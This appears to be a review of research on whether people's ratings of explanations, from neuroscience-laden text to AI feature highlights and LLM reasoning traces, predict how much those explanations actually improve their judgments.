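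Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, tested the usual account that explaining a zipper exposes the gaps in one's knowledge of zippers. They asked 240 people to rate their understanding of six devices, explain one, and then rate all six again. Ratings fell for the explained device and also for the other five. The effect held up in two further experiments, which added a control group who copied out a text instead of explaining anything. After trying to explain a zipper, people even claimed to know less about how snow forms.

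Making people explain things may not fully correct their false sense of understanding. If failing at one explanation lowers their confidence in everything, they become more modest without necessarily getting better at telling what they know from what they don't. In signal detection terms, their response bias may change while their sensitivity stays the same.

These experiments also concern people's prior understanding of devices, whereas a person taking advice reads someone else's explanation. In both cases, though, people judge their own understanding. A reader who follows every sentence of an explanation is in much the same position as a participant who has rated how well they understand a zipper but has not yet tried to explain it.

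### Irrelevant neuroscience

In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008) came closer to a reader's situation. They described real psychological findings and asked people to rate explanations of them. One finding was the "curse of knowledge", the tendency of people who know a fact to overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble switching to another person's point of view. The bad one was only that people make more mistakes when judging what others know, which is circular. Half of the explanations of each kind also mentioned brain scans and the frontal lobes, which added nothing to the reasoning.

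The 81 participants without training in neuroscience rated the explanations from −3 to +3. The second row of the table comes from *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024). Between 2008 and 2022, 887 German biology and biochemistry students rated explanations of only one phenomenon, the curse of knowledge, from −2 to +2.

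| Participants | Good, no neuroscience | Good, with neuroscience | Bad, no neuroscience | Bad, with neuroscience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices (2008) | 0.86 | 0.90 | −0.73 | 0.16 |
| Science students (2008–2022) | 0.83 | 0.28 | −0.04 | 0.07 |

In the original experiment, adding an irrelevant sentence about neuroscience barely changed the ratings of good explanations but raised the ratings of bad ones. It also raised the ratings that 22 students in a neuroscience class gave to bad explanations, but not the ratings given by 48 neuroscience experts, who liked good explanations less when they contained the irrelevant sentence. The science students in the later classroom reacted more like the experts.

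Väth and colleagues then ran a preregistered online experiment in which 430 people with varying expertise rated explanations of 18 findings. Adding neuroscience again raised ratings among people with little expertise, and the effect shrank as expertise rose. Good explanations averaged 0.89 and circular ones 0.20 on the 7-point scale, a small gap given that the circular ones explained nothing. Even some academics with years of experience gave circular explanations 2 or 3 points. Ratings depended about as much on which finding was being explained as on the quality of the explanation, so an experiment that used only one or two findings could easily mislead.

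Explanations with neuroscience are usually longer, and people prefer long explanations. In *Deconstructing the Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015) separated the effects of neuroscience and length, and found that each independently made explanations more satisfying. The effect is not limited to neuroscience. Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor examined other sciences in *Examining the Specificity of the Seductive Allure Effect*, and their later experiments found that, in several fields, people prefer explanations with irrelevant detail from a more basic science.

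Pictures of brains have much less influence than text. Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, tried to build on an earlier report that a brain image makes an article more credible. When that failed, they repeated the original study ten times with nearly 2,000 people. Combining all the data, they estimated that the image added 0.07 points on a 4-point scale.

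*Neuroscience Explanations Really Do Satisfy (NERDS)* (Bennett and McLaughlin, 2023) pooled 60 experiments with 13,088 participants. On average, irrelevant neuroscience raised judgements of explanations by 0.25 standard deviations. Results varied so much that a new experiment could plausibly find an effect anywhere from −0.22 to 0.72 standard deviations. There were also signs that null results had gone unpublished.

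Much of the variation came from what the experimenters asked. After removing outliers, Bennett and McLaughlin found an effect of 0.28 when people rated how satisfying or good an explanation was or how well they understood it, but only 0.09 when people said whether they agreed with it. They noticed this split only after seeing the data, so it needs a new test. Still, it suggests that "plausible" covers two different reactions, and that an explanation can improve how people feel about a text while hardly changing what they believe.

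Two of the pooled studies also tested performance. Rhodes, Rodriguez and Shah (2014) found that adding neuroscience to an article raised readers' ratings of their own understanding by 0.94 standard deviations, a large effect, but made them no better or worse at finding a flaw in the research the article described. In the other study, brain images made readers think they had understood a text better but did not change their scores on a comprehension test.

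### Detailed stories and simple causes

A circular explanation is uninformative, but it can still be true. To test whether people's preferences lead them away from the truth, experimenters therefore need a case where they know which answer is more likely. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, used the rule of probability that two things can't be more likely to be true together than either is alone.

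In Tversky and Kahneman's most famous problem, Linda is a bright and outspoken philosophy graduate who cared deeply about discrimination as a student. When 142 students were asked whether it was more probable that she is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller active in the feminist movement, 85 per cent chose the second. The second cannot be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Critics have objected that people may read "bank teller" as "bank teller who is not a feminist", in which case choosing the second is not a mistake.

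That objection is weaker when each person sees only one option. Tversky and Kahneman asked one group for the probability of a flood somewhere in North America the following year that would drown more than 1,000 people, and another group for the probability of an earthquake in California causing such a flood. The average estimate was 2.2 per cent for the flood and 3.1 per cent for the earthquake and flood together. The researchers also asked 115 professional forecasters about a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. The forecasters gave a higher probability when the question also included a Russian invasion of Poland.

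The earthquake supplies a cause, which makes the flood easier to imagine, so the longer story is lovelier in Lipton's sense but less likely. The two averages can't both be right, but the comparison doesn't show which was further off. The detail may have made the second group too confident, or the first group may have forgotten about earthquakes and guessed too low. If the first group forgot, the story would have reminded people of a relevant cause, and a careful reader could have used it to improve her estimate of floods in general.

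People often prefer simpler diagnoses. In *Simplicity and Probability in Causal Explanation* (2007), the psychologist Tania Lombrozo described aliens with two symptoms. One disease could explain both symptoms, or two other diseases could each explain one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 alien in 100 has the single disease and 1 in 5 has each of the others, independently. Then 1 in 25 has both of the others, so the two-disease explanation is four times as likely. Lombrozo found that people needed disproportionately strong evidence of this kind before they gave up the simple explanation. Those who committed to a simple but unlikely explanation later overestimated how common its disease was. However, people could overcome the preference when she stated the probabilities unambiguously.

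People do not consistently prefer either simple or detailed explanations. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* cites work in which people preferred explanations with more causes, and also explanations that only attach an empty label to the phenomenon. A designer therefore could not make explanations convincing just by making them all short or all long.

### Explaining a hypothesis raises confidence in it

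A person can become more confident in a claim just by working out why it might be true. Koehler (1991) reviewed the evidence in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*. In one of the experiments, people read a psychiatric patient's case history and explained why the patient might later have, for example, committed suicide or run for political office. They then rated the event they had explained as more likely, even though they knew the experimenters had made the event up.

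Koehler argued that to explain a hypothesis, people temporarily treat it as true. This changes how they see the problem, what evidence they look for and how they interpret it. They don't fully return to a neutral position afterwards. Asking them to explain a different outcome reduces the effect because it gives them another way to see the same facts.

The woman who read the gorilla paragraph also had a case for "yes" and none for "no". But Koehler's review mostly covers people who construct the explanation themselves, which takes more effort than reading one and may change their minds more. The added confidence also isn't always an error, since someone who thinks of a good reason for a true hypothesis should become more confident. Most of these experiments had no true outcome to score the new estimate against.

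### Ease of reading and the sense of understanding

Psychologists have proposed that one reason explanations feel better than they are is processing fluency, the ease with which a person takes in information. Readers notice when a text is easy to read but are poor at telling why. It may be easy because they understand the subject, or only because the print is clear, the words are familiar or they have seen the claim before. If they attribute the ease to the content, they will think they have understood it or that it is true.

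Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against the background. People judged the easy-to-read statements true slightly more often. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (2000), in *Birds of a Feather Conjoin Flawlessly (?)*, found that people considered the rhyming saying "woes unite foes" a more accurate description of human behaviour than "woes unite enemies". The advantage largely disappeared when people were told to separate the wording from the meaning, as one would expect if they had been confusing the two.

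Novices like a sentence about frontal lobe circuitry even though it makes a text harder to read, so fluency doesn't explain everything in this literature. The prestige of neuroscience, or a belief that brain-level causes are deeper, explains that result better. Fluency more naturally explains why people would trust a smooth paragraph in plain words.

In *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding* (2002), the philosopher J. D. Trout drew on such findings to argue that the feeling of having understood is often a product of overconfidence and hindsight bias, the tendency to think after an event that one could have predicted it. False theories have given their followers the same feeling. Trout held that a good scientific explanation is good because it is accurate, whether or not it gives anyone that feeling. The philosopher Henk de Regt replied that Trout had shown only that the feeling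 is unreliable, and that science still needs a different kind of understanding, the ability to use a theory.

In *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding*, Ylikoski (2009) also distinguishes understanding from the feeling of understanding, and argues that scientists, too, may overestimate how deeply they understand. He treats understanding as an ability to answer questions about what would happen if things were different. Experimenters can test that ability without asking people whether they feel they understand. For example, a reader who understands why gorillas look hairier should be able to say how a gorilla would look if its hair were equally dense but finer.

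### How often the preferences lead people right

Frank Keil, who helped discover the illusion of explanatory depth, thinks people can manage despite it. In *The Feasibility of Folk Science* (2010), he accepts that laypeople's explanations are coarse and full of gaps, but argues that scientists also get by with partial understanding because they can draw on what other people know. *Running on Empty?* adds that even children have strategies for judging experts and their explanations. On this view, a preference for mechanisms and detail helps people choose whom to believe, as in the example of the good mechanic.

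Several of the experiments support this view. People complied less at the copier when a request was large and the reason for it was empty. Lombrozo's participants accepted the complicated diagnosis when the numbers made it clearly more likely. Tversky and Kahneman asked what percentage of men in a survey had had heart attacks, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. About 65 per cent of people gave the second group the higher figure. When they asked for the number of men out of 100 instead, only 25 per cent did.

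The neuroscience experiments allow a more direct check, because the experimenters knew which explanations were circular. The novices in the 2008 study rated good explanations 1.59 points above bad ones when the explanations didn't include neuroscience, and 0.74 points above when they did. They still favoured the better explanation on average, but by only about half as much. In their second experiment, Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins had 255 people choose between a good and a bad explanation side by side. People usually chose correctly, except when only the bad one mentioned neuroscience.

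A similar argument applies to fluency. *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth* (Reber and Unkelbach, 2010) points out that repetition makes a statement easier to process, so if most of the statements a person hears are true, the ones that feel easy will tend to be true. Like the advisers' convincing reasons, ease stops being a useful cue if false statements feel easy as often as true ones.

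We can't tell from these experiments how often that happens outside the laboratory, because the experimenters chose the mix of cases themselves. Weisberg and colleagues made half of their explanations circular, and Lombrozo decided how rare each disease was. To estimate r and w, an experiment needs people to make a series of decisions with advice that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, and hardly any of these experiments did that. The people who rated the frontal-lobe sentence never had to act on it, and the people at the copier faced a choice with no correct answer.

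## Studies that compare ratings of explanations with performance

Researchers can test whether ratings predict performance only by collecting both for the same explanations. In six studies published between 2020 and 2026, they did this with tasks ranging from judging the fat in a meal to finding mistakes in a language model's arithmetic.

Researchers can test whether the kinds of explanation that people rate higher on average also make them more accurate, or whether a person who rates a single explanation highly is more likely to get that question right. The two tests can give different results. For example, people may rate photographs above lists on average but do better with lists, even if the photographs they rate highest help them more than other photographs do. Most of the evidence is about kinds of explanation, and no study compared more than six kinds.

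### Early experiments with simple explanations

The two oldest studies date from 2020 and used explanations far simpler than a chatbot's prose. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, showed people 24 photographs of meals and asked whether fat made up at least a given percentage of the nutrients on each plate. A simulated AI system gave an answer and an explanation for each meal, and was right on 18 of the 24. For half of the meals, the explanation was four photographs of meals that the system classed as similar. For the other half, it was a list of the main ingredients that the system had recognised. In one wrong answer, the system mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, an error that people could spot by comparing the plate with the example photographs.

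Sixty-five people made decisions with both kinds of explanation.

| Measure | Example photographs | Ingredient lists |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Helpfulness, from 1 to 5 | 3.65 | 3.92 |
| Share of people who preferred this kind | 37% | 63% |
| Accuracy when the system was right | 78% | 81% |
| Accuracy when the system was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People trusted and preferred the ingredient lists, but they caught more of the system's errors with the photographs. Each question had two possible answers, so the last two rows give the acceptance rates r and w. People accepted 78 per cent of right advice and 37 per cent of wrong advice with the photographs, against 81 and 52 per cent with the lists. Discrimination (d′) was therefore about 1.10 with the photographs and 0.83 with the lists. Overall accuracy was nearly the same, at about 74 per cent with the photographs and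 73 per cent with the lists, because only a quarter of the advice was wrong. If r and w stayed the same, the lists would give higher accuracy with a system that was right more than 83 per cent of the time.

In the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, people who saw explanations with the system's answers gave higher trust ratings and were more accurate than another 19 people who saw only the answers. Trust averaged 3.56 with explanations and 3.17 without, and accuracy was 74 per cent with explanations and 68 per cent without. The gain in accuracy is less certain than its p-value of 0.02 suggests, because the test treated 2,016 answers from 84 people as if they were independent. The researchers did get the same main results when they repeated the experiment.

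In a separate test of simulatability, 183 people saw the true fat content of each meal and predicted the system's answer. The preference reversed, with 62 per cent choosing the system that showed example photographs, though accuracy was 64 per cent with either kind of explanation. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people who must predict a system's answers have to study its explanations, and so prefer the kind that takes less thought. People who make their own decisions can skip a demanding explanation, and may take it as a sign of competence. Eleven others, mostly graduate students, made the real decisions while thinking aloud. Eight preferred the photographs too, perhaps because talking made them attend to the explanations. If so, a developer could reverse which kind of explanation people prefer by changing how closely they have to study it.

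*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) is the only one of these studies that tested whether ratings of individual explanations predict correct answers. In it, 32 students predicted the outputs of two kinds of classifier, one that labelled film reviews positive or negative and one that predicted from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Some tests used new cases, and others used edited versions of cases the students had seen explained. The students did each test first without explanations and then with them, and rated each explanation from 1 to 7 on the question "Does this explanation show me why the system thought what it did?"

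The explanations came from five methods. LIME gives a weight to each of a few important features, and Anchor gives a rule that almost always leads to the same output. Prototype shows a similar known case, and Decision Boundary shows a series of edits that would reverse the output. Composite combines the other four.

| Method | Rating, film reviews | Change in accuracy (points) | Rating, income records | Change in accuracy (points) |
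|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 4.78 | +1.0 | 5.36 | +11.3 |
| Anchor | 3.86 | +1.7 | 4.99 | +5.0 |
| Prototype | 4.45 | +3.7 | 4.20 | +1.7 |
| Decision Boundary | 3.85 | −1.9 | 4.61 | +5.3 |
| Composite | 4.47 | +3.8 | 5.10 | +0.3 |

On the income records, the highest-rated method also produced the largest gain, but the second-highest-rated produced almost none. The estimates are too rough to show much more, since their 95 per cent intervals extend about 9 to 13 points in each direction.

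Hase and Bansal found no evidence that students predicted more accurately with individual explanations they rated higher. On the film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 went with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points, and the range for the income records was almost the same. Both ranges are consistent with no association, but also with a substantial one. At five points per step, students would be about 20 points more accurate with explanations they rated 6 than with those they rated 2. Hase and Bansal point out that they have not shown that there is no association. Their analysis also counts correct predictions that students would have made without the explanation.

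One of their examples shows how an explanation can seem reasonable without helping. The classifier had labelled a review that began "A bittersweet film" as positive, and Anchor gave the word "bittersweet" as the reason. Students then had to predict the output for a version in which "teary" replaced "bittersweet" and a few other words had changed. Anchor's rule gave a reason for the original output but no information about a review without "bittersweet". Only 7 of the 13 predictions made for this item with explanations from the various methods were right.

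The students were told to rate how well an explanation showed the classifier's reasons, whether or not its output was correct. Their average ratings were still slightly higher for correct outputs, by 0.32 points on the reviews and 0.45 on the income records, but neither difference was statistically significant. If the differences are real, a high rating is slight evidence that an output is correct, just as the advisers' convincing reasons were slight evidence of a right answer when they accompanied 90 per cent of right answers and 80 per cent of wrong ones.

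### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output, such as "with a higher income, the application would have succeeded". Developers of these explanations often use "plausible" in a technical sense, to mean that a counterfactual resembles real data. Methods that search only for the smallest change can propose cases that would rarely occur, so some methods accept only realistic ones. Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022) expected this restriction to help people learn, and tested whether it does in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*.

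In one study, people played an online game in which they fed a pack of aliens up to six leaves from each of five plants. The more leaves of plant 2 the aliens got, the faster the pack grew, but only if the meal also contained one or two leaves of plant 4 or at least four of plant 5. The players did not know this rule. After every second round, the game showed them what they had fed the aliens and a combination that would have worked better. For 40 players, this was the better combination closest to what they had fed the aliens. The other 34 saw only combinations that appeared in the training data of the model behind the game.

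Suppose a player feeds the aliens only five leaves of plant 2. The closest better meal might add one leaf of plant 4, which shows her what was missing. The closest better meal in the training data might also contain three leaves of plant 1 and two of plant 3, so she can't tell which addition improved the meal.

In the twelfth and last round, players who saw the closest combinations had larger packs than players who saw the realistic ones, by 1.10 standard deviations. But the two groups did not differ significantly in how much they said the feedback had helped. On a five-point scale, the average rating was 3.70 with the closest combinations and 3.64 with the realistic ones. Two other questions about usefulness also showed no significant difference.

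The size of the effect is uncertain. Each round multiplied the size of the previous pack, so a few players who found the rule early could account for much of the final gap. Kuhl and colleagues also excluded 26 of the 100 players for reasons such as inattention, 10 from one group and 16 from the other. The two groups were about equally good at naming the plants that mattered.

Kuhl and colleagues suggest that the players may have found the closest combinations more plausible in the ordinary sense, because people tend to find a hypothetical event plausible when it is similar to what happened. The researchers did not ask the players to judge this, so the result does not show that people learn less from explanations they find convincing.

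A later study, *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (Chae, Lee and colleagues, 2025), found lower satisfaction with the explanations that seemed to help most. It concerned process monitoring, in which a program predicts how a case such as a loan application will turn out. Each of the 179 participants judged four loan applications with the help of a program that was right about two of them. They decided once after seeing the prediction and again after seeing an explanation. Some were shown feature weights, others a rule and others a counterfactual.

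Counterfactuals raised the number of correct decisions by 0.31 out of 4, feature weights by about 0.20 and rules by about 0.05. Satisfaction was in the opposite order. Everyone saw predictions from the same program, but some people believed that it was 96 per cent accurate and others believed that it was 63 per cent accurate. In the first group, satisfaction averaged 3.80 out of 5 for rules, 3.66 for feature weights and 3.41 for counterfactuals. The order was the same in the second group.

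But the evidence for this reversal is weak, because Chae and colleagues did not test whether the gain from counterfactuals was larger than the gain from feature weights. They tested each gain separately and found that only the one from counterfactuals was statistically significant.

Two of the reported averages also appear to contradict each other. The gain came mainly from people who saw counterfactuals and believed that the program was 63 per cent accurate. After the explanations, these people judged two right predictions and two wrong ones, and reportedly made 2.84 correct decisions and agreed with the program 3.48 times on average. Those averages add up to 6.32, but the sum cannot exceed 6. A person who agrees with all four predictions has two correct decisions and four agreements, which add up to 6. Rejecting a wrong prediction adds a correct decision and removes an agreement, so the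 sum stays the same. Rejecting a right prediction removes one of each, so the sum falls. At least one of the averages must therefore be wrong, unless the researchers scored the answers in a way they do not describe.

### Written rationales and reasoning traces

Joshi and colleagues found almost no relation between a rationale's usefulness and its similarity to a human-written explanation, the indirect measure of plausibility. Five people took the before-and-after test on each question, and the researchers used the majority's answers. They counted a rationale as useful if it corrected a wrong answer. Only 17.8 per cent of rationales were useful on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning, and 15.3 per cent on OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the association between usefulness and similarity was 0.041 for StrategyQA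 and 0.055 for OpenBookQA.

The definition may make the rationales look less useful than they were. On StrategyQA, people were right both before and after reading in 47.2 per cent of cases, where no rationale could count as useful. The rationales corrected at least a third of the answers that people first got wrong. The true share may be much higher, because people may have started with a right answer in some of the 35 per cent of cases where they ended up wrong. For the same reason, we can't calculate how the rationales changed accuracy. People were right 65 per cent of the time after reading, but may have been right anywhere from 47 to 82 per cent of the time before, so the rationales could have raised accuracy by up to 18 points or lowered it by up to 17.

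The weak association with similarity is also hard to interpret, because a rationale's category depends heavily on what people already knew. A rationale can be useful even if it is false. One question was whether Al Capone could have read works from the Harlem Renaissance. The rationale dated that movement to the late 1600s, more than two centuries too early, but people who read it changed their answer to "yes", which is correct.

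Joshi and colleagues had somewhat more success with a score that measured whether another language model could answer related questions better after reading the rationale. The score's association with usefulness to people was 0.227, which is still weak. This figure is not strictly comparable with those for similarity because the researchers used a different coefficient.

The models are also old. They were two sizes of T5 (2019) and an early version of GPT-3 (2020). On StrategyQA they answered between 57 and 67 per cent of questions correctly, not far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Current models are much more accurate, so we cannot judge from these shares how useful their rationales are.

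Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, tested reasoning traces from a much newer model, GPT-5. The model solved 27 problems in arithmetic, general knowledge and logic in each of six formats. The researchers kept only problems that it solved correctly in all six, then inserted an error into some of the traces. Fifty people from university classes each checked one problem in every format and picked the step with the error, if they thought there was one. They rated the formats on another problem and chose a favourite at the end.

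In plain chain-of-thought, the model works through the problem step by step. Plan-and-Solve adds a plan before the steps, Least-to-Most splits the problem into smaller questions, and Buffer of Thoughts starts from a general template. Self-consistency shows one of five chains of thought and how many of the five agreed on the answer. In the table, false alarms are the correct traces in which people reported an error.

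| Format | Preferred by | Errors located | False alarms | Ease of understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 60.0% | 12.5% | 3.66 |
| Plain chain-of-thought | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% | 4.12 |
| Self-consistency | 0% | 73.2% | 12.5% | 3.61 |
| Plan-and-Solve | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% | 3.62 |
| Least-to-Most | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% | 3.28 |
| Buffer of Thoughts | 14% | 52.2% | 17.4% | 3.08 |

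Lim and colleagues emphasise that people preferred Plan-and-Solve but found errors better with plain chain-of-thought. However, the three formats they compared were about equally popular, with 13 people preferring Plan-and-Solve, 11 chain-of-thought and 11 Least-to-Most. People found far more errors with chain-of-thought and Least-to-Most, where they located 90.5 per cent, than with Plan-and-Solve.

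Plain chain-of-thought also had the highest ratings for ease of understanding and for how much people would rely on it. Across the six formats, ease of understanding has a rank correlation of about 0.5 with locating errors and 0.7 with avoiding false alarms. For overall preference, the correlations are about 0.1 and −0.4. All of these figures are imprecise because there are only six formats.

The performance figures are also rough. Each person checked each format only once, so the scores for locating errors and the false-alarm rates are based on at most 50 answers per format in total. The difference between false-alarm rates of 7.7 and 20.8 per cent can't be more than about six or seven people. The researchers also inserted errors into the general-knowledge questions only for Least-to-Most and Buffer of Thoughts, so the other formats' scores for locating errors come only from arithmetic and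 logic. This may have put Buffer of Thoughts at a disadvantage, and it makes the high score for Least-to-Most more impressive.

### Which ratings track performance

Overall preference, trust and satisfaction are poor predictors of which explanation will help people most or least. Sometimes they do match performance. People trusted the meal-rating system more when it gave explanations, and they were also more accurate. On the income records, LIME had both the highest rating and the largest gain. A developer who chose the most popular explanations would therefore sometimes choose well, but couldn't tell from the ratings which choices were good.

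Ratings of how easy an explanation was to understand tracked performance better in the study of reasoning traces, but not in the other studies. For every meal in their study, Buçinca and colleagues asked people whether they understood how the system had made its recommendation. The ratings for photographs and ingredient lists did not differ significantly, although people were 15 points more accurate with the photographs when the system was wrong. Chae and colleagues report that people found counterfactuals slightly harder to understand than the other styles of explanation. An explanation may be easy to follow because it makes the reasoning clear, or because it leaves out what a person would need to check.

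Questions about a particular use may be more informative. When Lim and colleagues asked which format made errors easiest to locate, Least-to-Most got 13 votes, plain chain-of-thought got 10, and no other format got more than 6. People had located the most errors in those two formats. But Least-to-Most also got the most votes, 16, as the best format for critical evaluation, although people raised the most false alarms with it. People can notice that a format helped them find something suspicious without knowing whether it was really an error.

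Similarity to a human explanation has the least support as a substitute for testing performance, though among these studies only Joshi and colleagues examined it, with old models and a flawed definition of usefulness. It is still unclear whether ratings of single explanations predict performance, because Hase and Bansal had too few answers to rule out a moderate association. A better test would have one group rate many explanations, and randomly assign other people to answer the same questions with or without them. Each explanation would then have a rating and an estimated effect on accuracy, and the ratings would not depend on whether the rater had already agreed with the answer.

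## Experiments with highlights and charts, singly and pooled

Researchers have seldom measured how much each individual explanation helps, but they have often randomly assigned people to make decisions with or without explanations. Most of these experiments used feature attributions. On a text or picture, these usually appear as highlights over the influential words or regions. For a table, such as a loan application, they may appear as a bar chart of how much each entry counted for or against approval, or as a short rule that lists the decisive entries.

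### Separating the explanation from the advice

In the standard design, some people work without help, others see an AI system's prediction for each case, and others see the prediction with an explanation. To measure how much explanations help, researchers must compare people who saw them with those who saw only the prediction, not with those who had no help.

An AI's help can look impressive compared with no help when the AI is much more accurate than people are. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) lists eight earlier experiments of this kind. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1 per cent of the time alone and 74.6 per cent with an AI's help. The AI alone was right 87 per cent of the time, so people would have gained far more by copying its answers and ignoring the explanations. In all eight experiments, the AI alone was more accurate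 than people who had its help.

### Beer reviews, book reviews and law-school questions

Bansal and colleagues wanted to know whether explanations could produce complementary performance, so they chose questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. In two of the tasks, people judged whether reviews were mostly positive or negative. One task used 50 beer reviews and the other used 50 book reviews, and the AI classified 42 correctly in each. The third task used 20 four-option logic questions from a preparation book for the American law-school admission test. The AI answered 13 correctly.

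Everyone who had the AI's help saw its prediction and its confidence as a percentage. One group saw nothing more. For the reviews, other groups also saw LIME highlights, either of only the words that favoured the predicted answer or of the words that favoured each answer, in two colours. An adaptive version highlighted the opposing words only when the AI's confidence was below its median. Another group saw adaptive highlights that one of the researchers had chosen by hand.

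No automatic method gave reasonable explanations for the law questions, so a researcher shortened the book's explanations of the correct answers and wrote arguments in the same style for the wrong ones. The AI's wrong answers therefore came with explanations as polished as those for its right answers.

Each group had about 100 people, 1,626 in all. For the reviews, participants earned extra money if they scored above 90 per cent, which they couldn't do by copying the AI.

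On the beer reviews, unaided people averaged 82 per cent accuracy. People who saw the AI's prediction and confidence averaged 89 per cent, and people who also saw highlights for the predicted answer averaged 88. The difference between the two assisted groups was not statistically significant, and explanations made no significant difference on the other two tasks. Every group with the AI's help, with or without explanations, was more accurate than either unaided people or the AI alone.

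Although average accuracy was similar, people accepted different advice. People who saw an explanation tended to do better than people who saw only the AI's confidence when the AI was right, but worse when it was wrong about a beer review or a law question. A review had only two possible answers, so on the beer reviews both acceptance rates, r and w, must have risen. Such a change barely affects overall accuracy because there were 42 right predictions and only 8 wrong ones, so accepting one more of every 100 right predictions makes up for accepting five more of every 100 wrong ones.

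The book reviews were an exception. Highlights for the predicted answer improved performance on the AI's errors by 5 per cent. Most people could judge these particular reviews correctly on their own, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants relied on the AI less after seeing it make obvious mistakes.

The confidence percentages already gave people a good idea of where the errors were. In each set of reviews, the AI was right about 24 of the 25 with the highest confidence and 18 of the 25 with the lowest. To raise accuracy further, an explanation had to help people find the 7 errors in the low-confidence group. The adaptive highlights made people agree with uncertain predictions less often but did not significantly improve accuracy. A person who rejected all 25 low-confidence predictions would have corrected 7 errors and made 18 new ones.

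Few people seem to have used the explanations to check the AI. Bansal and colleagues coded 409 written comments on how participants had used the AI's help, including some from people who had seen no explanation. Only 17 people mentioned using the explanation to judge the AI's reasoning, while 29 mentioned using the highlights to read faster. Fok and Weld, who both worked on this experiment, later argued that explanations help when they let people verify an answer.

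### Incomes and repeat offences

*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment with all three groups of the standard design. Half of the 300 participants predicted from census records whether someone had a high income. The other half predicted from criminal records whether a defendant had reoffended within two years. For each task, 50 people worked alone, 50 saw an AI system's prediction, and 50 saw the prediction with an Anchor rule. Everyone judged 50 cases. The AI was right about 84 per cent of the time on incomes and 69 per cent on reoffending.

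On the income task, people who saw only predictions were more accurate than people who worked alone (p < 0.01), and so were people who saw predictions with rules (p < 0.001). Adding rules to the predictions did not significantly improve accuracy (p = 0.28). Alufaisan and colleagues point out that without a prediction-only group, the experiment would have seemed to show that explanations help. On the reoffending task, unaided people were right 63.7 per cent of the time, and neither predictions nor rules made a significant difference.

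Participants accepted right advice more often than wrong advice, so they could tell the two apart to some extent, especially on the income task. The rules did not significantly change this ability or how often people followed the AI. In the beer review experiment, by contrast, highlights made people accept both right and wrong advice more often. Perhaps a rule is less persuasive than a highlighted phrase, but the two experiments differed in too many other ways to tell. Only 14 of the 200 people who had the AI's help were more accurate than the AI on their 50 cases. Ten of them had seen only predictions, and four had also seen rules.

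Alufaisan and colleagues argue that their sample was large enough to rule out low statistical power as the reason for their null result. They had planned for a medium-sized effect. But with 50 people in each group, the estimated effect of an explanation is uncertain by about 0.4 standard deviations in either direction, and with 100 in each group, as in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, by nearly 0.3. Neither experiment could have reliably detected a small benefit or harm.

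### Pooling the experiments

A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments to give a more precise estimate. Because tasks differ in difficulty, researchers first divide the difference between two groups' average scores by the standard deviation, the typical spread of individual scores. An effect of 0.5 means the groups' averages differ by half a standard deviation.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) pooled classification experiments from nine articles. *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (Haag, 2024) expanded the collection to 14 articles, and *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) expanded it to 27. The table gives their estimates with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

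| Analysis | Explanation and advice, compared with no help | Explanation and advice, compared with advice alone |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, 9 articles | 0.59 (0.39 to 0.79) | 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30) |
| 2024, 14 articles | 0.48 (0.21 to 0.75) | 0.09 (−0.01 to 0.18) |
| 2026, 27 articles | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) |

The estimate of what explanations add has hardly changed as the evidence has grown, but it has become more precise. The 2022 estimate used 11 comparisons with 999 observations. The 2026 estimate used 68 comparisons with 7,706 participants, and it is the only one of the three estimates that differs significantly from zero. The three analyses share many experiments, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

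The effect is also very small. Individual scores had a standard deviation of 5 or 6 percentage points on the beer reviews, and 9 among unaided people on the reoffending task, so an effect of 0.09 standard deviations would be a gain of between half a point and one point. An experimenter would need about 1,900 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. Compared with no help, the gain is roughly 3 to 5 points, nearly all of which comes from the advice.

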